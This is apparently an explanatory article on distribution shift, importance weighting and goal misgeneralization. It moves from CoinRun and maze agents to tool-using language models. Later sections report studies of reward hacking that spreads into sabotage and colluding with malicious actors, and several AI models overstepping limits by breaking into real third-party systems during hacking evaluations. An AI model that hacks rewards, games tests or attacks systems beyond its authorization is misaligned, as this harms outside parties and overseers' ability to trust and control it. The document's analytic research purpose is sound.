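With some labelled deployment examples, engineers can measure how much of a performance drop comes from a changed rule. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new rules on a shared distribution, which favours inputs that are common in both training and deployment:

s(x) ∝ p_train(x) · p_deploy(x) / ( p_train(x) + p_deploy(x) )

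They then split the change in risk into three parts:

R_deploy − R_train = ( E_s[L_old] − E_train[L_old] ) + E_s[ L_new − L_old ] + ( E_deploy[L_new] − E_s[L_new] )

The middle part is the effect of the changed rule. The first part comes from the change in the mix of inputs between training and the shared distribution, and the third from the change between the shared distribution and deployment. In the request example, the assistant's error rises by 26 points, from 8.5% to 34.5%. About 79% of the requests in the shared distribution are routine, so the three parts are 3.7, 19.1 and 3.2 points.

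By this measure, the changed rule accounts for 73% of the drop. But the error left by perfect weights was 12 points, or 46% of the drop, because it averages the same rule change over deployment inputs, only half of which are routine. Both figures are correct, but they average the rule change over different inputs. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the exact choice of shared distribution.

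They used the method on census data to diagnose a model that predicts whether people have a job. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the drop to a change in the rule. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. When they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, but the rule was stable and all ages were present. Reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

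They also examined a method that trains an image classifier to use features that look the same in training and deployment. The method reduced the loss from shifted features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between features and answers, and overall it did no better than ordinary training. Making the features look the same can discard information that the right answers depend on.

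In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the decomposition more widely to build a benchmark called WhyShift. They studied tables of census, taxi and road-accident data, mostly comparing one place with another. Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of training and deployment datasets, and in 87% of those pairs a changed rule accounted for over half of the drop. The table shows seven selected examples.

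| Data and shift | Accuracy lost | Share due to a changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
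| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift by resampling people of different ages within California, as an example where the inputs changed but the rule did not. The 87% figure covers only large drops, so it does not mean that the rule changes in 87% of all shifts. It is also weak evidence about language models. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the rule changes in tables, and they expect fewer in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the answer. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which studied 7,650 shifts between places, gives the same explanation for tables. Much of the text that AI assistants handle fits this description less well, because the right way to handle a request can depend on the sender's identity, the current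 policy or what the user wants, and the text may mention none of these.

### When preferences change

Language models learn from human preferences, which can change while the prompts stay the same. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for DPO, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses. Standard DPO weights old and new comparisons equally, so it treats a change in preferences as noise.

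Suppose people compare the same two responses every month, preferring response A for six months and response B for the next four. The prompts and responses are the same throughout, so every importance weight is 1, and a model trained in the standard way learns that people prefer A 60% of the time. Son and colleagues instead weight each comparison by its age. The newest comparisons have weight 1, and each time step back multiplies the weight by a number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.7, the model learns that people prefer B 78% of the time, but the effective sample size falls to about 54% of the original.

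These weights help because some of the labels date from after the change. Joint weighting relies on the same kind of information, since it uses labelled deployment examples to weight inputs and answers together. Son and colleagues tested their method on simulated drift, for example by labelling older comparisons with one reward model and newer ones with another. It clearly outperformed methods that ignored time, and it matched standard DPO when preferences stayed the same.

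It can be hard to tell whether a person's preference has changed at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to repeated questions about 6–20% of the time on average. They changed their answers more often when the choice was harder.

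A changed answer does not by itself show concept shift. Someone with a constant 90% chance of choosing patient A follows a fixed p(y|x) but will sometimes give different answers on different days. Better evidence of real change is that models fitted to the same participant's answers in separate sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. For the 153 participants whose answers and models were least stable, a model trained on one session also became less accurate over later questions in three of four tests.

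Giving recent answers more weight suits a person whose views have changed, but it wastes data if their answers are merely noisy. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish changed views from noise, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons too. Even a real change may not be one an AI system should follow. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired.

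## Why can reweighting miss the wrong goal when the reward has not changed?

An agent can fail in deployment even when the correct action in each situation stays the same. If the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the training data contain no evidence about which one the agent has learned, and importance weighting cannot add any. The standard demonstration uses a video game.

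### The coin that moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents handle levels they weren't trained on. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, hits an obstacle or has taken 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on thousands of them and test it on others.

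In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 game levels for 200 million steps, always with a coin at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which in training always led to the coin.

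An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it in many levels, so its score means little without a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. Chance cannot explain the difference in a sample this large, but Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they show, the trained agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

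The coin always sat next to a wall in training, so "go to the wall" would have worked as well as "move right". To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 runs in which it got that far. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same training levels.

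Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin randomly placed in 0 to 20% of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere during training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and their *coinrun videos* show it going for the coin wherever it is. That agent's training didn't cover most of the test positions, but it did include levels in which moving right and getting the coin called for different behaviour.

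### Why this is covariate shift

In CoinRun, the input is the screen image, and the right answer is the action that best leads to the coin. The coin earns 10 points in both training and the test, and nothing else earns any, so the best action for any given screen is the same in both. Only the frequency of the screens changes, which makes this a covariate shift.

If the input recorded only that the agent had reached the end of the level, this would look like concept shift, because reaching the end would earn the reward in training but often not in the test. The full screen also shows where the coin is, so the rule linking input to reward is the same in both.

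The rule is fixed, then, but coverage fails, because no training level has its coin in the middle.

### Why no set of weights can break the tie

For an agent, it is easiest to let x stand for a whole level. Let L(π, x) be the expected loss of a policy π on that level, such as the probability that it fails to reach the coin. The weighted training risk is

R_w(π) = Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · L(π, x)

Policy A goes to the coin, as intended, and policy B moves right. Suppose that in every situation that can arise in a training level, A and B choose each action with the same probability. Both start a level in the same place, so they are equally likely to take each first action and to reach each next situation, and the same is true at every later step. Their losses are therefore equal on every level that occurs in training, and

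R_w(A) − R_w(B) = Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · [ L(A, x) − L(B, x) ] = 0

Every term in the sum is zero, because either the level never occurs in training or the two policies do equally well on it. Any finite weights therefore give A and B the same risk, whether they are exact density ratios, flattened, capped or picked by hand. The result also holds for any finite sample of training levels, and for worst-group training, because A and B have the same loss in every group.

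If A and B both always reach the coin in training, they each have zero weighted training risk. But if A always reaches the coin in deployment and B misses it in 90% of levels, their deployment risks differ by 90 percentage points.

Two real policies will rarely match exactly. If their losses differ by at most ε on every training level, and the weights average 1, then

|R_w(A) − R_w(B)| ≤ Σ p_train(x) · w(x) · |L(A, x) − L(B, x)| ≤ ε

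Weights can magnify a difference between policies only if it is concentrated in some of the training levels. If the policies differ by at most 1 point on every level, no weighting can produce a gap of more than 1 point.

The argument also applies to language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example contained exactly two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when an expression had none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. "Ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit all ten examples equally well, so no weighting of the examples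 could favour one over the other. Likewise, no weighting of the training data could distinguish a language model that always behaves well from one that misbehaves only under a condition that never arises in training.

According to Shah and colleagues, which policy training produces depends on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others, and on chance, such as the network's random starting point. Importance weights can also change the course of training, so a weighted run might reach A where an unweighted run reaches B. But the weighted risk is no reason to expect this, and the reverse could equally happen.

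Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it relies on simpler features or because it brings reward more often. In one of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training supported "go to the yellow thing" no more than "go to the line", so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the way it learned.

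### When distinguishing situations are rare

The tie breaks as soon as training contains some distinguishing situations. Suppose these make up 0.1% of levels in training and 90% in deployment, and the proxy policy fails on all of them and succeeds on the rest. Its unweighted training risk is 0.1%, which is easy to overlook. The importance weight of a distinguishing level is 0.9/0.001, or 900, and that of any other level is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. With these weights, the proxy policy's training risk is 90%, the same as in deployment.

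The correction is expensive in examples. The second moment of the weights is

E[w²] = 0.001 × 900² + 0.999 × 0.1² ≈ 810

so 100,000 training levels have an effective sample size of about 123. The table gives the same calculation for other training shares, with distinguishing levels always making up 90% of deployment.

| Distinguishing share of training | Number in 100,000 levels | Proxy policy's unweighted risk | Weight of a distinguishing level | Effective sample size |
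|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 9 | 12,300 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 90 | 1,230 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1% | 900 | 123 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 12 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.001% | 90,000 | about 1 |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | infinite | none |

If only 0.001% of levels distinguish the two policies, a sample of 100,000 levels has about a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the policies then tie exactly on that sample.

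Even 100 levels where moving right fails to achieve the intended goal may not be enough to teach that goal. A large network could memorize those levels and move right in all the others, just as image classifiers memorized the few birds on unusual backgrounds.

Engineers also have to know which levels to upweight. They could learn this from a sample of deployment levels, but one may not exist until the agent is already in use. Without it, they have to guess which proxy the agent might have learned. Weights based on the wrong features don't increase the share of distinguishing levels. For example, if the weights depend on a level's length and number of enemies, and neither is related to the coin's position, distinguishing levels still make up 0.1% of the weighted data.

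Guessing which situations will become common after training can be difficult even in a simple game. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Apples earned reward, while shields protected the agent but earned none. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always around, so it made sense to concentrate on shields. In the test, episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training rewards were enough to tell the two goals apart, but a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough in training. Engineers could have given more weight to the few moments without monsters, but only if they had foreseen that the agent's own success would make such moments common. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered these moments without any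 reweighting, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Distinguishing situations can be common and still penalize the wrong goal too lightly to change what the agent learns. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and then placed it randomly within a region around that corner. The agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent that heads for the corner loses little when the cheese is nearby.

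### How much error a proxy policy can hide

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn these considerations into a formal model. They write V(π; θ) for the expected reward that a policy π earns on a level θ under the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less. They then sort levels into two kinds:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
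- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns more than C less than the best possible reward under the intended goal.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is a change in the mix of levels, where C-distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1. The original CoinRun test has α = 0, and the example above has α = 0.001 and β = 0.9.

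Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes average reward over the training levels. Real training stops a little short of the optimum, so they allow a shortfall of up to ε, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies

V(π; train) ≥ max V(train) − ε

V(π; deploy) < max V(deploy) − β · C

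The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses no reward on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment it loses more than C on a share β of levels. With α = ε = 0.001, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.001 of the best training reward can fall more than 0.45 short of the best deployment reward.

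The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and training may still find a better one. Exact weights would raise the distinguishing share of the training objective from 0.001 to 0.9, so any policy within 0.001 of the best weighted reward would also be within 0.001 of the best deployment reward. If α = 0, no weights can raise the share.

The second theorem replaces average reward with regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible reward on a level:

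G(π; θ) = max V(θ) − V(π; θ)

An adversary chooses the mix of levels that gives the current policy the highest expected regret, and training looks for the policy whose highest regret is lowest:

minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

Here Λ is any distribution over the available levels. If a policy comes within ε of this minimum, then for every deployment distribution over those levels,

V(π; deploy) ≥ max V(deploy) − ε

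A policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. Neither α nor β appears in this guarantee, and nobody has to identify the proxy goal.

The guarantee weakens if the adversary doesn't quite find the worst mix of levels, or if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level. Using regret also matters because an adversary that minimized reward could fill training with unsolvable levels, where the intended and proxy policies both earn nothing. Those levels have zero regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains no regret by choosing them.

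### Replaying old levels and making new ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three maze games. Distinguishing levels made up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training mix. The researchers then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which drew levels at random from the fixed mix, produced the intended behaviour only when the mix contained a substantial share of distinguishing levels.

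| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the first game, ordinary training still produced the wrong goal when 1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, although 2% was enough to prevent most failures in CoinRun. The threshold depends on the game and on how easily the network learns the proxy. The researchers designed the second game to favour the proxy by showing the dish's position in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese's in only one.

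The study compared two kinds of adversary. One, robust prioritized level replay, draws levels from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and repeatedly trains the agent on those with the highest regret. This is a form of reweighting, but the weights come from the agent's failures, so engineers can calculate them without deployment data. The other, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make new ones, for example by moving walls or the agent's starting position.

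In the first game, every regret-based method led to the intended behaviour when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. The adversaries usually found these rare levels and made them a much larger part of training. ACCEL did best when it could calculate regret exactly, and that version led to the intended behaviour in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

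The exact calculation of regret used an algorithm that solves each maze, and engineers would not have such an algorithm for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current reward on a level with the highest it has ever earned there. This estimate failed badly in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels in that game had few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck. Its best result was well below what was possible, so the estimated regret was too low for the adversary to prioritize those levels.

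At α = 0, the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, so level replay can never show the agent one, as the equal-risk argument implies. ACCEL had the same limitation in the main experiments because its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate set of experiments, the researchers allowed edits that could, such as moving the cheese to a random place. ACCEL could then prevent goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, because the new levels provided evidence that no reweighting of the original levels could.

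To create that evidence, designers need a simulator or some other way to train the agent in situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, once the adversary has found them. The guarantee covers only levels that the simulator can generate. For the company's assistant, designers might generate requests with every combination of danger and sender, including a request from an employee's account to delete the backups. They would not have to suspect that the assistant had learned to check only outsiders, but they would have to vary the sender. If they cannot create any distinguishing situation before deployment, they need to get information some other way, such as by having the agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

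The reward must also be reliable in rare situations, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions can be wrong. A person who has graded thousands of ordinary requests may never have thought about how to handle a dangerous request from an employee. If the grader marks it wrongly, a regret-seeking adversary could make the problem worse by devoting much of the training to misgraded requests.

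### What shapes behaviour outside coverage

When the training data leave the goal undetermined, the agent's behaviour may still follow a pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The other 96 were copies of these twelve, trained further with a red or black object as the goal, usually a new one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

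Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7% of pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely consistent, even outside the training distribution. But the scores were fitted to choices in test mazes, so this result does not show that the researchers could predict the preferences from the training data.

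Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If both goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. In that case, reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change its final preferences.

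Brown and Young also built a model, which they call latent policy gradients, to predict preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent by ten numbers, z, one for each colour or shape. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ · S z

where the matrix S describes how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Training on a goal raises the goal's value to about 1/τ, where τ is a constant that they fit to the data. If training runs long enough, the numbers change to

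z_new = z + [ (1/τ − φ · S z) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] · Sᵀφ

Suppose shapes are twice as salient as colours, there is no confusion between features, and all values start at zero. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a red diamond. The table gives the value of each feature as a multiple of 1/τ.

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
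| Red diamond only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

"Red" already has some value when the second stage begins, so the agent has less to learn about diamonds, whose value reaches only 0.64. The value of crosses stays at 0.80. The agent therefore ends up valuing a red cross at 1.16 and a red diamond at 1.00, although the diamond was its most recent goal. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer the red diamond.

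Brown and Young fitted the full model's 57 adjustable constants to 298 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives they tried. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also made good predictions for agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

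Engineers would need more than training data to use such a model. Brown and Young had to watch many agents make choices in unfamiliar mazes before they could fit the constants. It is unclear how far their results apply to other systems, because they used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent. Their agents mostly generalized by shape, whereas the agent that had learned to find a yellow line usually followed the colour.

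## What happens when a model is given new tools and real consequences?

The agents in those experiments could only move through mazes, and going to the wrong object harmed nobody. A language model agent acts through tools, which are programs it can call to search records, send messages or delete files. A new tool can put it in situations it never encountered in training, and a tool connected to a live system can make its mistakes harmful.

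For an agent that uses tools, the input x is all the information it has when it chooses its next step, including the request, its tool descriptions and the results so far. The right answer y is the step it should take. Different changes in tool use break different conditions for importance weighting.

| Change | Example | Condition that fails | Can weights on existing data correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
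| Familiar tools in new proportions | Refunds rise from 2% to 20% of calls | None: this is covariate shift | Yes, with enough examples of refunds |
| Unseen tool | The company adds a tool that deletes backups | Coverage | No |
| Familiar call with a new effect | "Archive" now erases the original file | Fixed rule: this is concept shift | No |
| Hidden key fact | The same call reaches a live system instead of a test copy | Fixed rule, given what the agent can see: this is an omitted variable | Only if the data record the fact |

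In the refund example, each recorded refund has a weight of 10 and every other call has a weight of 0.82. The effective sample size of 10,000 recorded calls is then about 3,800, which is workable.

A shift is harder to notice when it involves a fact missing from the model's input. Suppose 99% of training tool calls reach test copies, where the assistant should go ahead, and 99% of deployment calls reach live systems, where it should stop and ask. If the visible input is the same in both, every importance weight is 1, even though the right action has changed for almost every call.

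Whether a tool's new effect counts as concept shift depends on what the agent can see. If the description of "archive" now states that archiving erases the original, that description is part of the input. The right rule is still to act on the current description, but the training data doesn't cover descriptions like this one.

### Tools the agent has never used

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with reinforcement learning in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. Of the test tasks, 168 needed only tools from training. The other 417 needed at least one tool from an app the agent had never used, and the agent saw that tool's description only at test time. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model.

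| Training method | Seen tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| Worst-group training | 67.9% | 54.7% |
| ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% |

Worst-group training, which reweights groups according to their loss, improved results on seen tools by almost 10 points. Results on unseen tools fell by 2 points, which could be due to chance. Reweighting familiar tools gives the agent no experience with unfamiliar ones.

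The unseen tools were still partly familiar, or the standard agent would have done much worse. Searching for a song in a music app resembles searching for a product in a shop. Fang and colleagues found that standard training led the model to represent calls from the same app similarly, even when they did different things. Their method groups calls by function, so that experience with one search tool helps with another. In effect, it describes tools coarsely enough to restore coverage. Like other coarse descriptions, this can hide important differences, since "delete" may be harmless in a shopping list and disastrous in a backup system.

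They also found that agents need some trial and error with unfamiliar tools. A method that rewarded agents for matching the calls in a known solution cut the average from 31.6 calls per task to 20.9, but success on unseen tools fell to 54.0%. A mistaken call wastes a turn in a simulated app but might delete a customer's records on a live system, so the exploration that helps an agent learn a new tool can be dangerous.

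### Altered tools and impossible tasks

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about places, using 12 tools for looking up addresses, distances and ticket prices. One version learned by imitating correct runs, and another by reinforcement learning. They then changed the tools and stated each change in the agent's tool descriptions.

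| Change at test time | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Adult ticket tool multiplies the price by 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| Adult ticket tool now handles only service fees, and a new tool gives ticket prices | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Tools must run in the reverse order | 39.7% | 43.6% |

These scores cover all the test tasks, but only about a third involved prices, so the imitating agent probably did much worse on the tasks that used the altered ticket tool.

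The descriptions stated the changes, so an agent could have handled them all by reading the descriptions. But the descriptions never changed during training, so "use the tool as described" and "use the tool as remembered" called for the same behaviour, and no weighting of the training runs could separate the two rules. Reinforcement learning happened to favour following the description when the price factor changed, but both agents largely kept to the remembered order when the order was reversed.

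An undocumented change to a tool is worse than a documented one because the agent can discover it only from the tool's results. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible but wrong values from tools far less often than explicit errors.

The study also included tasks that could not be completed, because a necessary tool returned a fatal error and there was no alternative. The model should have said so, and before training it did in 12.2% of cases. After it had learned to imitate successful runs, the rate fell to 0.2%. Lv and colleagues then replaced part of the training data with altered runs, some of which ended in a justified refusal, and the rate rose to 99.6%. They attribute the original failure largely to coverage, since the successful runs contained no refusals. Importance weights could not have helped, because there were no refusals in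 the data to weight more heavily.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning failed differently, often acknowledging the error and then inventing an answer anyway. Its training rewarded correct, well-formatted answers and never rewarded declining to answer, so the reward may have contributed as much to this failure as the situations missing from training.

These results come from one small model and a dozen artificial tools, so they are better evidence about which changes cause failures than about how often current models would fail.

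### Safe in chat, misaligned with tools

Training and use can also differ when a model is trained on conversations and then used to take actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They taught a model about such hacks, through its prompt or through invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the hacks worked. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious actors.

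The researchers then gave the model safety training based on human feedback, using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it acts through tools. Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and changing how the training prompts described the hacking.

The hacking itself, one of two separate failures in this study, began with a faulty reward, which makes it specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization. Density-ratio weights would have kept the faulty reward and changed only how much each task counted. Engineers could have given the hackable tasks zero weight, but only after identifying them.

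The later failure looks like a coverage problem. Reweighting chat prompts cannot distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in chat. Varied safety training added situations in which the two differ. But the term "goal misgeneralization" fits only loosely, because safety training on chat prompts left in place a tendency the model already had rather than teaching it a proxy goal. Brown and Young's maze agents similarly kept preferences from an earlier stage of training.

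To study how reliably reward hacking spreads into wider misbehaviour, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used programming-contest problems and three kinds of hack. In one setting, the prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 invented documents about the hacks. For comparison, they ran the same training with the hacks disabled.

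All four models learned to hack in most runs with the prompts, but only the two Olmo models did with the documents alone. Those two then gave misaligned responses 5.7% to 12.8% of the time, averaged over six tests. Most of this comes from one test, which measures whether the model would frame a colleague. The worst run scored 65% on that test and averaged 2.4% on the other five. The comparison model of the same size as the one in that run had also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so the effect of hacking is less certain at that size.

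Golechha and colleagues' replication used different models and tasks from Anthropic's study. It also revised the grading to remove false positives, such as gibberish that had counted as misaligned. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. Overall, Golechha and colleagues found that hacking appeared consistently but wider misalignment did not.

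In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on a varied set of hackable coding tasks, without documents or hints. Both models learned to hack often, but the training produced no sign of misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study. The same models did become broadly misaligned when trained directly on bad examples, so they were capable of it. One possible explanation is that the invented documents present reward hacking as a character trait, while a model that discovers hacks by itself learns only a set of tricks.

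Reward hacking therefore does not always lead to wider misalignment. Neither follow-up repeated the chat-based safety training, so the evidence for a gap between chat and agentic behaviour still comes from Anthropic's models.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several Claude models caused real harm during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six test runs in which this happened, which the company found by reviewing 141,006 runs. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident.

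All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database.
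- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut it down on schedule. It searched for another, broke into an unrelated system, and stopped after recognizing a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but the command did not work, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine.

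In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had described the internet as simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It identified two faults in their behaviour: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

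The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the tool results from the run, each in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps.

### What changed when researchers edited the evidence

To find out what drove the attacks, the researchers returned to particular moments in the runs, edited what the model had seen and let it continue. The table shows how often it still acted against outside systems. For Opus 4.7, the figures include cases where it only read pages or data.

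| Model | Edit | Still acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before committing to publish | None | About 45% |
| | Added signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | Stated outright that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, at the real company's site | None | 69% |
| | Added a registration record for a long-established business | 67% |
| | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
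| | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The added signs of reality raised the share of continuations in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88% at the point in the table, but they did not significantly change what it did. Even after the outright statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of continuations.

Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training environments are simulated. If 99% of a model's past situations were simulated and it finds a clue that is ten times as common on real systems, Bayes' rule gives only a 9% chance that the system is real. If half of its past situations had been real, the same clue would give a 91% chance. This error would be a form of label shift, and reweighting the training data could correct it if the data contained enough real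 systems. But if a mistaken starting assumption were the only fault, Mythos 5 should have become more cautious as it came to think the target might be real. It did not, which suggests that it was also reckless.

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but it assumed it had permission and questioned this only 1.5% of the time in the replayed attacks. Supplying the missing fact about authorization stopped the attack.

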